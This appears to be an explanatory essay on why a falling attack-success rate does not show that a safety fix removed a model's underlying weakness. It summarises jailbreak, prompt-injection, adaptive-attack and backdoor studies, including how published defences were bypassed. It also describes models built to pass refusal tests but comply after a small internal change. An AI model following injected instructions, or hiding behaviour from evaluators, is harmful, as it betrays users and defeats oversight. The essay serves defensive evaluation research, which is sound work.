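# Why a drop in attack-success rate does not show that a safety intervention removed the underlying failure route

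## What does an attack-success rate measure, and what would removing a failure route mean?

An attack-success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful under stated conditions. Developers of large language models use it to measure how often hostile inputs make a model do something it should not do. To check a repair, they run a set of attacks before and after the change and compare the two rates. If the rate falls from 60% to 1%, the two numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the weakness behind the attacks is gone, or whether it remains and the model has only learned to handle the attacks in the test.

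The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update for policymakers, lists falling success rates for prompt injection attacks among the year's improvements. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes figures for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Schneier sees this as progress on specific cases but holds that general prevention is impossible. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes a bolder view of the same release, based largely on a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. How well that result supports the headline depends on what the rate estimates.

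### Attacks, judges and interventions

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training and obtains an output its developer forbids. For example, someone might request a phishing email as part of a story whose hero has to write one. In a prompt injection, hostile instructions override the task that the developer or user set. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injections, in which the attacker types the instructions, from indirect ones, in which the attacker plants them in material the system will fetch. For example, an attacker might hide text in a web page that instructs a browsing assistant to forward the user's mail.

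The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. For the phishing request, a second language model might read the reply and return 1 for a usable email and 0 for a refusal. If 200 harmful requests produce 12 replies marked 1, the ASR is 6%.

A safety intervention is any change meant to reduce a failure. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of causal methods in language-model security, sort jailbreak defences into those that act while the model runs, by checking its inputs, outputs or generation process, and those that alter the model's parameters. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a defence of the second kind. The paper collected between 830 and 1,330 cases in which a model refused a plain harmful request but answered the same request inside a jailbreak, then trained the model to respond to both alike.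 Its stated aim was to lower the attack-success rate while keeping the model useful for legitimate requests.

An attack-success rate (ASR) describes only the inputs tested, so the claim that a model has become safer depends on an inference to other inputs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a clinical trial, where the survival rate describes the participants and a doctor who prescribes the drug must infer that it will work for other patients. The paper treats an ASR as an estimate of the probability of success under a threat model, which consists of a criterion for success, a distribution over the attackers' goals, and the conditions under which attackers work. It also warns that the name is misleading, because most published rates count the goals achieved rather than the individual attacks that succeeded. The number of tries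 per goal and the judge's errors can therefore change the rate even when the model stays the same.

The choice of setting can also change the attack-success rate substantially. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's documentation that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. These figures estimate different things, and a reader who knew only the first would have had no reason to expect the second. The zero for Opus 5 has a similar limit. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all relevant ones, zero successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The result gives no bound for other kinds of scenarios.

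### A simple model of a failure route

"Failure route" is a working term for the internal or system-level process by which a class of inputs leads to the unwanted behaviour. The route might be a small group of neurons, a general habit such as treating quoted text as an instruction, or a chain of steps through the software around the model. Engineers cannot always trace it to a specific part.

Routes are different from attack families, which are groups of attacks that share one idea but differ in wording or detail. Many families may use the same route. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence of this. In most cases, all the jailbreaks it examined reduced the activity of the same internal feature connected with refusal. The paper interprets this as suggesting a shared mechanism, though the observation does not establish one. If the interpretation is right,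 a developer could train against several families one by one and leave the shared mechanism untouched.

A small piece of notation makes the difference easier to handle. For an input x, the chance of failure through one route is

p(x) = r(x) × h(x)

where r(x) is the chance that x activates the route and h(x) is the chance that the activated route yields the harmful output. Other routes add their own chances. If they operate independently, the total chance of failure is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − r × h), and when every term is small this is close to their sum. With an error-free judge and one attempt per input, the expected ASR is the average of that total over the inputs in the test.

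A route has been removed when it no longer produces the failure for any input in the stated class. Either h falls to near zero, so that activation does no harm, or r falls to near zero for every input in the class. The class has to be stated because no finite test covers all possible text. For example, a developer could claim to have removed the route for "any instruction that arrives inside a web page", and that claim could be true or false.

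Suppression means the failure no longer appears on some inputs, but the route that produces it remains. In the notation, r has fallen on inputs like those in the test, while r and h are about the same as before on other inputs.

The test measures only the average of r × h across inputs, so it cannot determine r and h separately. If a route has r = 0.75 and h = 0.8 on every tested input, the failure rate is 60%. An intervention could lower that rate to 1% by cutting h to about 0.013, or by leaving h at 0.8 and cutting r to 0.0125 on the tested inputs alone. More tests of the same kind would measure the 1% more precisely but would not show which of the two had happened.

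A route is load-bearing when blocking it stops most of the failures in question. Zhao and colleagues supply the underlying measure, the average causal effect, which is the expected outcome with a component switched on minus the expected outcome with it switched off. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark for agent harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and stored data), provides an example at the level of the whole system. The full attack succeeded in 72 of 279 matched cases, or 25.8%. Removing any single element of the attack's life cycle lowered success by at least 90%, and without the trigger none of the 72 attacks worked. Several elements of one attack can therefore be load-bearing at once. Locating a load-bearing component inside a model's activations is much harder and requires experiments that change those activations directly.

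### Ten attack families and two repairs

A hypothetical model obeys any text presented as a message from its operator, the company that deploys it. Ten equally common attack families exploit this weakness, and each succeeds 60% of the time. The developer's test covers four of them.

Model A is trained on those four families. It learns to recognise and refuse them, and their success rate drops to 1%. The other six still succeed 58% of the time, a little less than before because some of the training carries over. Model B is repaired differently, so that it no longer treats the mere claim to be the operator as a source of authority. All ten families now succeed 1% of the time against it.

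| | Four tested families | Six untested families | All ten families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model A | 1% | 58% | 35.2% |
| Model B | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The 35.2% is the weighted average 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 58%. Both repairs eliminate more than 98% of successful attacks on the test, but Model A's repair eliminates about 41% of them over all ten families. The 41% figure assumes that attackers keep using the ten families equally. Attackers who notice which four have stopped working will switch to the other six, where 58% of attacks succeed.

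Much of the problem in this example comes from the overlap between the training and test families. If the developer had drawn four test families at random, the chance of drawing exactly the four that Model A had learned would have been 1 in 210, and the average result over many such draws would have been the correct 35.2%. Real tests seldom choose families at random. Li and colleagues describe defence datasets in which a few well-known injection patterns dominate, and they link this to the high rejection rates that defended models reach on standard benchmarks.

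Measured rates can vary as much across attack families as the invented ones do. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks and ran them against ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average success rate, 9.13%. Fifteen of the attacks never worked on it, but one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%. A test containing only the fifteen failed attacks would have given it a success rate of 0%. GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5%, with individual attacks ranging from 0% to 94%. These results show that an average can hide gaps of this size, but they do not explain the gaps, because the study compared different models at one time rather than one model before and after a repair.

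The mix of attack families in a test can also change the average success rate. In a red-teaming challenge, an organised attempt to break a model, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) found impersonation and fictional scenarios in 51% of the dialogues, while success rates across its seven families ranged from 9.4% to 17.2%. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) reports much wider differences in attack strength, with some families nearly harmless even against undefended models and others at the top of the severity scale. It concludes that aggregate success rates "conflate defense quality with benchmark composition". A developer can lower an average by adding weak attacks to the test, without meaning to deceive anyone.

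### What a lower rate leaves open

A drop in ASR is compatible with four explanations, and more than one of them can hold at once.

Removal is one possible explanation for a drop in attack-success rate, and nothing in the argument so far makes it unlikely. Some interventions work well beyond the attacks used to train them. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rescales selected attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. One version, whose harmful training examples were plain requests with no jailbreaks, rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, almost the same as the 96.58% for the version trained on three attack families. A defence that had only memorised the phrasing of known jailbreaks could not have done this. The result does not show whether r or h fell, but it makes a narrow kind of suppression much less plausible.

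Suppression on recognised inputs is the explanation that fits Model A, and there is direct evidence that defence training can produce the recognition this requires. Li and colleagues gave models two harmless questions in a single prompt. On one benchmark, an undefended Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. After a common form of defence training, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first only 6%. The model had probably learned to reject text late in the prompt because injected instructions in the training data tended to appear there. These experiments measured how often models wrongly refused harmless text, not how often they missed attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that defence training teaches models to recognise trigger words, and that attacks without those words evade detection.

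Filters outside the model can suppress a failure in the same way. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a detector blocked 94.53% of the original injection pages before a browsing agent could read them. But when an attacker had 64 attempts to revise each page, the detector lowered the agent's failure rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 used pages that the detector had let through. When a page got through, the agent was as likely as before to follow the injected instructions.

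With external filters, it also matters whether the failure route is removed from the model or only from the product. VentureBeat reported that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The safeguards lowered the rate without changing the model. If they stopped every input in the stated class, a developer could fairly say the route had been removed from the product, but anyone running the model without them would still face the original weakness.

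A third possibility is that failures shift to another route. An agent might stop obeying commands on web pages but start obeying the same commands when it reads them in its own saved notes. A test that uses only web pages would show an improvement. In the notation, h has fallen for the first route while r or h has risen for a second, and the test contains few inputs that activate the second. The original route may be gone in this case, so even good evidence of its removal would not prove that the system fails less often.

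The rate may also drop because the measurement changed. In one attack family in *FailureScope* (2026), a judge model marked 73% to 100% of runs as successful, depending on the model under attack, but the execution logs showed that no agent had made the network call that success required. Scoring those runs from the logs instead would lower the rate to zero without any repair.

The same reasoning applies to tests that involve no attack. Suppose a developer asks a model 500 ordinary questions and a judge marks 100 answers as misaligned, meaning that they express aims or values the developer did not intend. After further training, the judge marks two. The share has fallen from 20% to 0.4%, and it is again an average of r × h over the tested inputs. If the behaviour now appears only when the context contains some cue from the earlier training data, and none of the 500 questions contains that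 cue, r is near zero but h is unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise extend their argument to tests for stereotyping and memorised text. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) make the point about refusal rates by deliberately building models that refuse as reliably as their safe originals but comply after a small change to their internal activations. They offer these models as proof that this can happen and make no claim about how common it is.

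Unlike most users, attackers search for the inputs on which r is still high. If the test questions resemble everyday use, and that use does not change, a low share of misaligned answers can predict fairly well how often users will encounter the problem, even if the failure route remains.

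## How much of a drop can come from the way success is counted?

Two attack-success rates (ASRs) can differ because the models differ or because the counting differs. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that the quantity an ASR estimates depends on both the threat model and the aggregation rule, which turns many attempts at a goal into one verdict. In their account, two rates support a claim about safety only if the threat models and aggregation rules match (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence however many patients it enrolled.

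Running the same test script before and after a repair removes much of the drop that comes from how success is counted, but not all of it, because the same judge can make different errors on the repaired model's answers.

### Attempts per goal

The paper's main example is a comparison of two jailbreaks that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a method that searches for a suffix to add to the prompt scored 0.31, and a method that varies the model's sampling settings scored 0.89. They drew one response per goal for the suffix method. For the sampling method, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. With 392 draws, even a goal with a 1% chance of success per response succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

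In their own tests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under nearly all sampling settings, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the sampling became more random. They also took 160 requests from another study and gave each one, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The original study, which used one response per request and a different judge, had reported 31%. A developer who made 50 attempts per goal before a repair and one attempt afterwards could therefore report a large drop even if the repair changed nothing. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also finds that the observed rate rises with the number of samples, and that most of the rise comes early.

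Even with equal numbers of attempts, an average can hide different risks. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The reported rate is the average of that chance over all prompts. Here are three ways in which a repaired model could have a single-attempt rate of 1%:

| How the 1% is spread over prompts | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
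|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 5% of prompts succeed 20% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% of prompts always succeed, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An attacker who has one particular goal and is willing to retry many times does best against the first model. Retrying doesn't help against the third, but an attacker who would accept any of several hundred goals will soon find one that always works. The third pattern is also more direct evidence that the failure route survives, because the failure still occurs every time on those few prompts. The developer can read them and look for what they share.

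Real distributions tend to lie between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the spread of p with a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives the resulting rate over N attempts as

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α = 1 and β = 99, for instance, the mean is 1% and the formula reduces to N / (N + 99), so the rate is 33.6% at 50 attempts and 83.5% at 500. But *Depth, Not Breadth* also found that a single Beta curve could not represent its own data, in which some harmful behaviours appeared on nearly every draw and a long tail appeared rarely. One attack on an undefended Llama model rose from 49.9% at one attempt to 95.0% at a hundred. Had every behaviour shared the same 49.9% chance,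 ten attempts would have been enough for 99.9%. A developer therefore needs the success rate of each prompt, or at least the rate at several attempt budgets, to know what a low average means.

### Errors that change with the repair

A judge can err in two directions. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. If a is the true probability of success, the real successes contribute TPR × a to the reported rate and the failures contribute FPR × (1 − a). With one attempt per goal, and error rates that do not vary within a system,

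expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula to two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. At a true rate of 0.5, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.8 requires TPR to exceed FPR by 0.6 but does not determine either value. A TPR of 0.76 with an FPR of 0.16 gives 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. A TPR of 0.90 with an FPR of 0.30 gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. If the higher score came before a repair and the lower one after it, the measured rate would have fallen by nearly a quarter even though attacks worked just as often.

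A judge whose error rates stay constant cannot produce a drop like this. The formula rearranges to FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a, so the measured change is the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, a true fall from 60% to zero would appear as a fall from 52% to 16%, which understates the improvement. Judge error can make a repair look better than it is when the repair changes the judge's error rates.

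A change in the style of a model's answers can lower the measured success rate. Training on refusals might teach a model to open with an apology or surround its answer with warnings, and a judge that relies on such features will then miss more harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested this on 596 human-labelled responses by adding one refusal sentence to the start of the harmful ones and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts, while a classifier trained for the task reversed 0.4%. Two annotators checked 80 responses whose verdicts had flipped under this or similar wrappers and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 harmful. In two of those disagreements, the refusal sentence had misled one of the annotators.

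For the judge Qwen2.5-7B, the reversal rate was 83%. If training taught a model only to apologise before complying, and false positives were negligible, an ASR of 60% measured with this judge would fall to about 10%. However, Gao added the sentences by hand, so the experiment shows how judges react to a change of style but doesn't measure how often real repairs cause one. The judges were small open models with untuned instructions, and the 88% figure comes from 16 responses.

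*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that judge error also depends on which model wrote the answer. The study compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. On plain harmful requests, one widely used judge was 45% accurate for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for answers from a larger Gemma model, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures probably understate judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. For the same reason, they give little information about harmful answers that judges miss. The study did not test defended models, but it warns that answers from models with circuit breakers may be even harder to judge, because this defence trains a model to produce meaningless text when someone asks for unsafe content.

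The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the scores were 64% and 36%.

False positives also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 64% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated unchanged requests. The success rate was 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% when the model Qwen3 graded the answers, and about 42% on an informal manual review. The paper leaves open how many of the extra successes under repeated sampling are real and how many are incoherent answers that the grader wrongly accepted.

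Developers can correct for known errors. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

which returns 0.5 for both systems in the example. To use it, people have to label one sample of responses from before the repair and another from after it, and both samples must include responses that the judge passed as harmless. Gao suggests a simpler correction for judges that flag too much, which is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. That is risky in a before-and-after comparison, because precision falls as real successes become rarer. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, precision is 75% at a true rate of 50% but under 14% at a true rate of 5%. A developer who reused the old 75% would report about 25% for a model whose true rate was 5%.

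### Zero successes

If none of n independent trials succeeds, the highest true success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value of a that satisfies (1 − a)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 trials, this upper bound is about 1%. A single success in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%, so finding no successes rather than one lowers the bound by only about 0.6 percentage points.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and repeated draws on the same goal are not independent trials. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives an upper bound of 3.6% for a test condition with no successes, which matches the exact two-sided bound for 100 independent goals. The one-sided bound used above would be 3.0%. Counting 100 draws on each of those goals as 10,000 independent trials would shrink the two-sided bound to about 0.04% without adding any new goals.

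A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack would have worked without it. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) examined four policy settings for AI agents, including user confirmation and a ban on outgoing network traffic. Under each setting, a judge recorded no successful attacks in the same 130 episodes, which would put the upper bound on the attack-success rate at 2.8%. But after matching episodes by model, attack template, rerun and sandbox mode, Bhatti and Vaddina counted only ten as informative, which raised the bound to 30.8%.

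The cause of those zeros is also unclear. The released material contained no software to enforce the policies, and none of the 520 defended records showed a blocked action, though 86 contained policy language. Bhatti and Vaddina regard this as consistent with the agents noticing the attack and declining to follow it. The network ban may never have operated, so the zeros do not show that it closed the route.

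Zero recorded successes is even weaker evidence when the judge misses harm, because it limits only TPR × a, the rate of successes that the judge can detect. Gao measured a TPR of 0.174 for Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, so 300 trials with no recorded successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.7%. For the weakest judge in the study, with a TPR of 0.059, the limit would be about 17%.

### What counts as a success

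The attack-success rate can also fall because the model stops doing something that was never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten requests about political activities from a published test set and compared them with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. One request clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. An intervention that taught a model to refuse all ten would lower its attack-success rate, mostly by making it refuse questions it could arguably have answered.

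A success criterion can also be too narrow, and a 2026 re-evaluation of two published backdoor repairs shows how much this can matter. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model through its training data and switched on by a trigger, a particular feature of the input. The researcher fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that a short line in the prompt made them answer ordinary questions with one fixed refusal sentence. Both repairs begin by finding the attention heads with the largest causal effect on that sentence. Head ablation sets the output of those heads to zero. The vector method adds up their average activations on triggered prompts and subtracts the sum from the activations at one layer.

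The original metric counted an attack as successful only if the exact refusal sentence appeared. On Llama, the vector method lowered that rate by 95%. The researcher then had a language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and asked how far good answers had returned:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after the repair) / (share expected without the trigger)

Llama gave good answers to 65.6% of the questions without the trigger, and to 30.5% with the trigger present and the vector method applied. The behavioural attack-success rate, meaning the share of good answers lost to the trigger, was therefore 53.6%, a reduction of 46%. On Qwen, the reduction was 75% when only the exact refusal sentence counted as a success, and 28% by the behavioural measure. Head ablation on Llama had appeared to remove about 30% of the successes, but the model still refused about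 99% of the triggered questions, so the real reduction was 1%. In 58 of 256 answers, it had only reworded the refusal, such as by changing "I am sorry" to "We are sorry".

The exact-sentence metric was also misleading about which layer to repair. By that measure, the vector method worked best on Llama at layer 20, where 69.5% of the answers were a slightly shortened version of the planted refusal. Layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals. The 46% reduction comes from layer 11, and the tenfold difference implies a reduction of only about 5% at layer 20.

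The behavioural measure also has a weakness, because it counts damage from the repair as if it were the backdoor. For instance, head ablation made both models refuse some harmless questions that contained no trigger. A low share of good answers can therefore mean that the backdoor survives, that the repair has harmed the model, or both. The reworded refusals are better evidence that the backdoor survives, since general damage would be unlikely to produce a near copy of the planted sentence in more than two thirds of the answers.

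One researcher ran this project, using two small models, 256 test questions and a planted behaviour that was itself a refusal. The model that sorted the answers agreed with 91.4% of 280 manual labels, and after reviewing the disagreements the researcher put its accuracy at 95.4%. With 256 questions, sampling error on the share of good answers is about six percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap between 95% and 46%. It is unknown how often other repairs would show a similar gap.

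## Does the drop survive an attacker who adapts to the intervention?

If testers collected their attacks before the repair, a low attack-success rate shows only how well the repaired model resists those attacks, and a real attacker can write new ones.

A static test uses attacks fixed in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker develops or optimises inputs against the intervention itself, usually by revising them based on how the defended system responds. If the intervention has only suppressed the failure on familiar inputs, a good search should find other inputs that still trigger it. If the intervention has removed the route for a whole class of inputs, no search within that class should succeed by that route, however long it runs.

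*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores each by how close the system came to the forbidden behaviour, selects the most promising, and updates the pool or the method before proposing again. Gradient methods use the model's weights to calculate which changes of wording would make the desired output more likely. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model and rewards it for progress. In search methods, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and the better versions are kept for the next round. Human attackers carry out the same steps by hand. A record of success or failure alone does not show which failed attempt came closest, so Nasr and colleagues had a critic model grade each attempt from 1 to 10 and passed written feedback to the model that did the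 rewriting.

### The precedent in image classification

Researchers on image classifiers met this problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all presented as secure against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless, so attacks that followed it failed.

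These defences lowered the attack-success rate by disrupting the attacker's search for misclassified images, but those images still existed. Some defences passed each image through a processing step that has no usable derivative. Athalye and his co-authors kept that step when they ran the classifier, but treated it as if it left the image unchanged when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough to guide the search. With this and two related techniques, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, under the conditions that each defence's own paper had set. Four of the seven, tested without any additional adversarial training, ended with an accuracy of 0%.

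One of the two remaining defences, adversarial training as Madry and colleagues practised it, kept 47% accuracy under attack. It chooses the network's weights θ by solving

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, L the error, and δ any change up to a fixed size. The inner maximum means that every training step uses attacks fitted to the weights as they stand at that moment. Training on a fixed collection of attacks replaces this maximum with a list, and a model can reduce its error on a list by learning whatever the items happen to have in common. Nasr and colleagues regard only the first kind of training as having given image classifiers meaningful robustness. Even that robustness covers only the kinds of change searched during training, and Athalye and colleagues note that it is limited when the attacker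 measures the size of δ differently.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack-success rates near zero. They chose attacks to suit each defence instead of running every attack on every defence, and checked the successful ones by hand. This check was needed because an optimised attack can exploit the scoring as well as the model. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attack scored highly by repeating a phrase many times, which showed almost nothing about the defence.

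Three of the defences train the model on known attacks. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions in retrieved material. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents that use tools, had a reported success rate of 2% against it, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Against Circuit Breakers, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests. It also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, a defence trained to keep instructions separate from data.

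Prompting defences did no better. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. It succeeded 98% of the time against a third defence, which uses an optimised safety prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, three of the four detectors that screen text for injections let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate. Adaptive attacks succeeded against one of them, MELON, in 95% of cases.

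The headline pairs compare an old test with a new attack. A comparison of defended and undefended models under the same search is more informative about the route, and Nasr and colleagues supply one for the AgentDojo tasks:

| System | One fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
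| with Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign (trained from Llama 3.3 70B) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The search stopped after 800 queries, and the medians exclude tasks on which it never succeeded. MetaSecAlign's training eliminated about 86% of the fixed attack's successes but only 4% of the adaptive search's. Spotlighting hardly changed either rate on Gemini, so there was little apparent protection to lose on that model. The 1% figure comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which alone had already limited the fixed attack to 5%. On GPT-5 Mini, a zero success rate was misleading even without an added defence.

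The human part of the study was an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections, watched the agent respond and tried again, without being told whether a defence was running. They beat every challenge, but the share of individual submissions that succeeded was often very small. On one challenge, adding MELON to Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning cut that share from 11.1% to 0.4%. A developer who saw only the 0.4% figure might have concluded that the problem was solved, even though participants had beaten the challenge.

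The study left out designs that fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because the attack cannot succeed on most of the study's tasks once the plan is fixed. The 12 defences are therefore not a random sample of those available.

### How far later results agree

Two papers from 2026 found very different gaps between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences on two small models. For each defence, it recorded the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed one.

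| Qwen3-4B | Best fixed attack (420 cases) | Best adaptive attack (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| Average of all seven defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |

The two columns use different cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, chosen because a simple fixed attack had already worked there on the undefended model. Some of the rise therefore comes from the choice of cases. Comparing each defence with the undefended row in the same column removes much of this effect. Measured this way, the defences eliminated an average of 53% of successes under fixed attacks and 27% under adaptive ones, so about half of the apparent benefit survived. This varied widely by defence,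 with PIGuard's protection nearly vanishing and Prompt Sandwiching doing about as well under adaptive attacks as under fixed ones. With 40 cases, a rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 40%, so the lower rows can't be reliably ranked.

The paper also tested the obvious remedy of adding machine-generated attacks to the training data. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning generated them, but it settled on two successful templates and kept varying those. After the model was trained on these attacks, the average attack-success rate over five unseen attack families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, though it rose from 25.7% to 30.7% on one of them. A fresh adaptive search still succeeded 40% of the time. Optimising the attacks had not reproduced the inner maximum of Madry's formula, because the optimiser was not rewarded for leaving a template that worked.

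The second paper, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that operate websites. The test pages had ordinary-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to harmful destinations that the screenshot did not show. An attack counted as successful only if the agent finished the harmful action, such as typing credentials into a fake sign-in page. Attacks succeeded in 89.3% of runs against an undefended agent that could read both the screenshot and a list of the page's elements. SnapGuard, which screens screenshots, lowered that rate to 15.9%. After the attacks were revised for up to ten rounds per page, the rate rose to 80.6%.

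SnapGuard's attack-success rate was low mainly because plain borders in the browser screenshots pushed most pages below the threshold of a visual-complexity check. Nearly all its alarms came from that check, which had little to do with recognising an attack. An attacker allowed to change the page's background and wording was able to undo the borders' effect.

DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's task. Adapting the attack to it raised the attack-success rate only from 70.4% to 74.1%, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the defence had blocked few of the original attacks and also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. For a second type of agent, which sees only screenshots, the rate with DeAction rose from 60.9% to 88.3%. A small difference between static and adaptive rates can mean that a defence holds up or that it blocked few attacks even before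 the attacker adapted, so the undefended rate is needed to distinguish the two.

### Did the successful attack use the same route?

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working attack to refute a claim that a defence is robust, whereas the defender has to show that no attack works. A claim that the intervention removed a particular route is harder to refute, because a successful attack may have used a different route.

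Model B from the first section no longer trusts someone just because they claim to be the operator. An adaptive attacker might still get it to misbehave by presenting the harmful step as something the user's own task requires. The attack-success rate under search could therefore reach 95% even if the original repair did what its developer said. An unrestricted search measures the total chance of failure over all routes and tends to find the easiest one.

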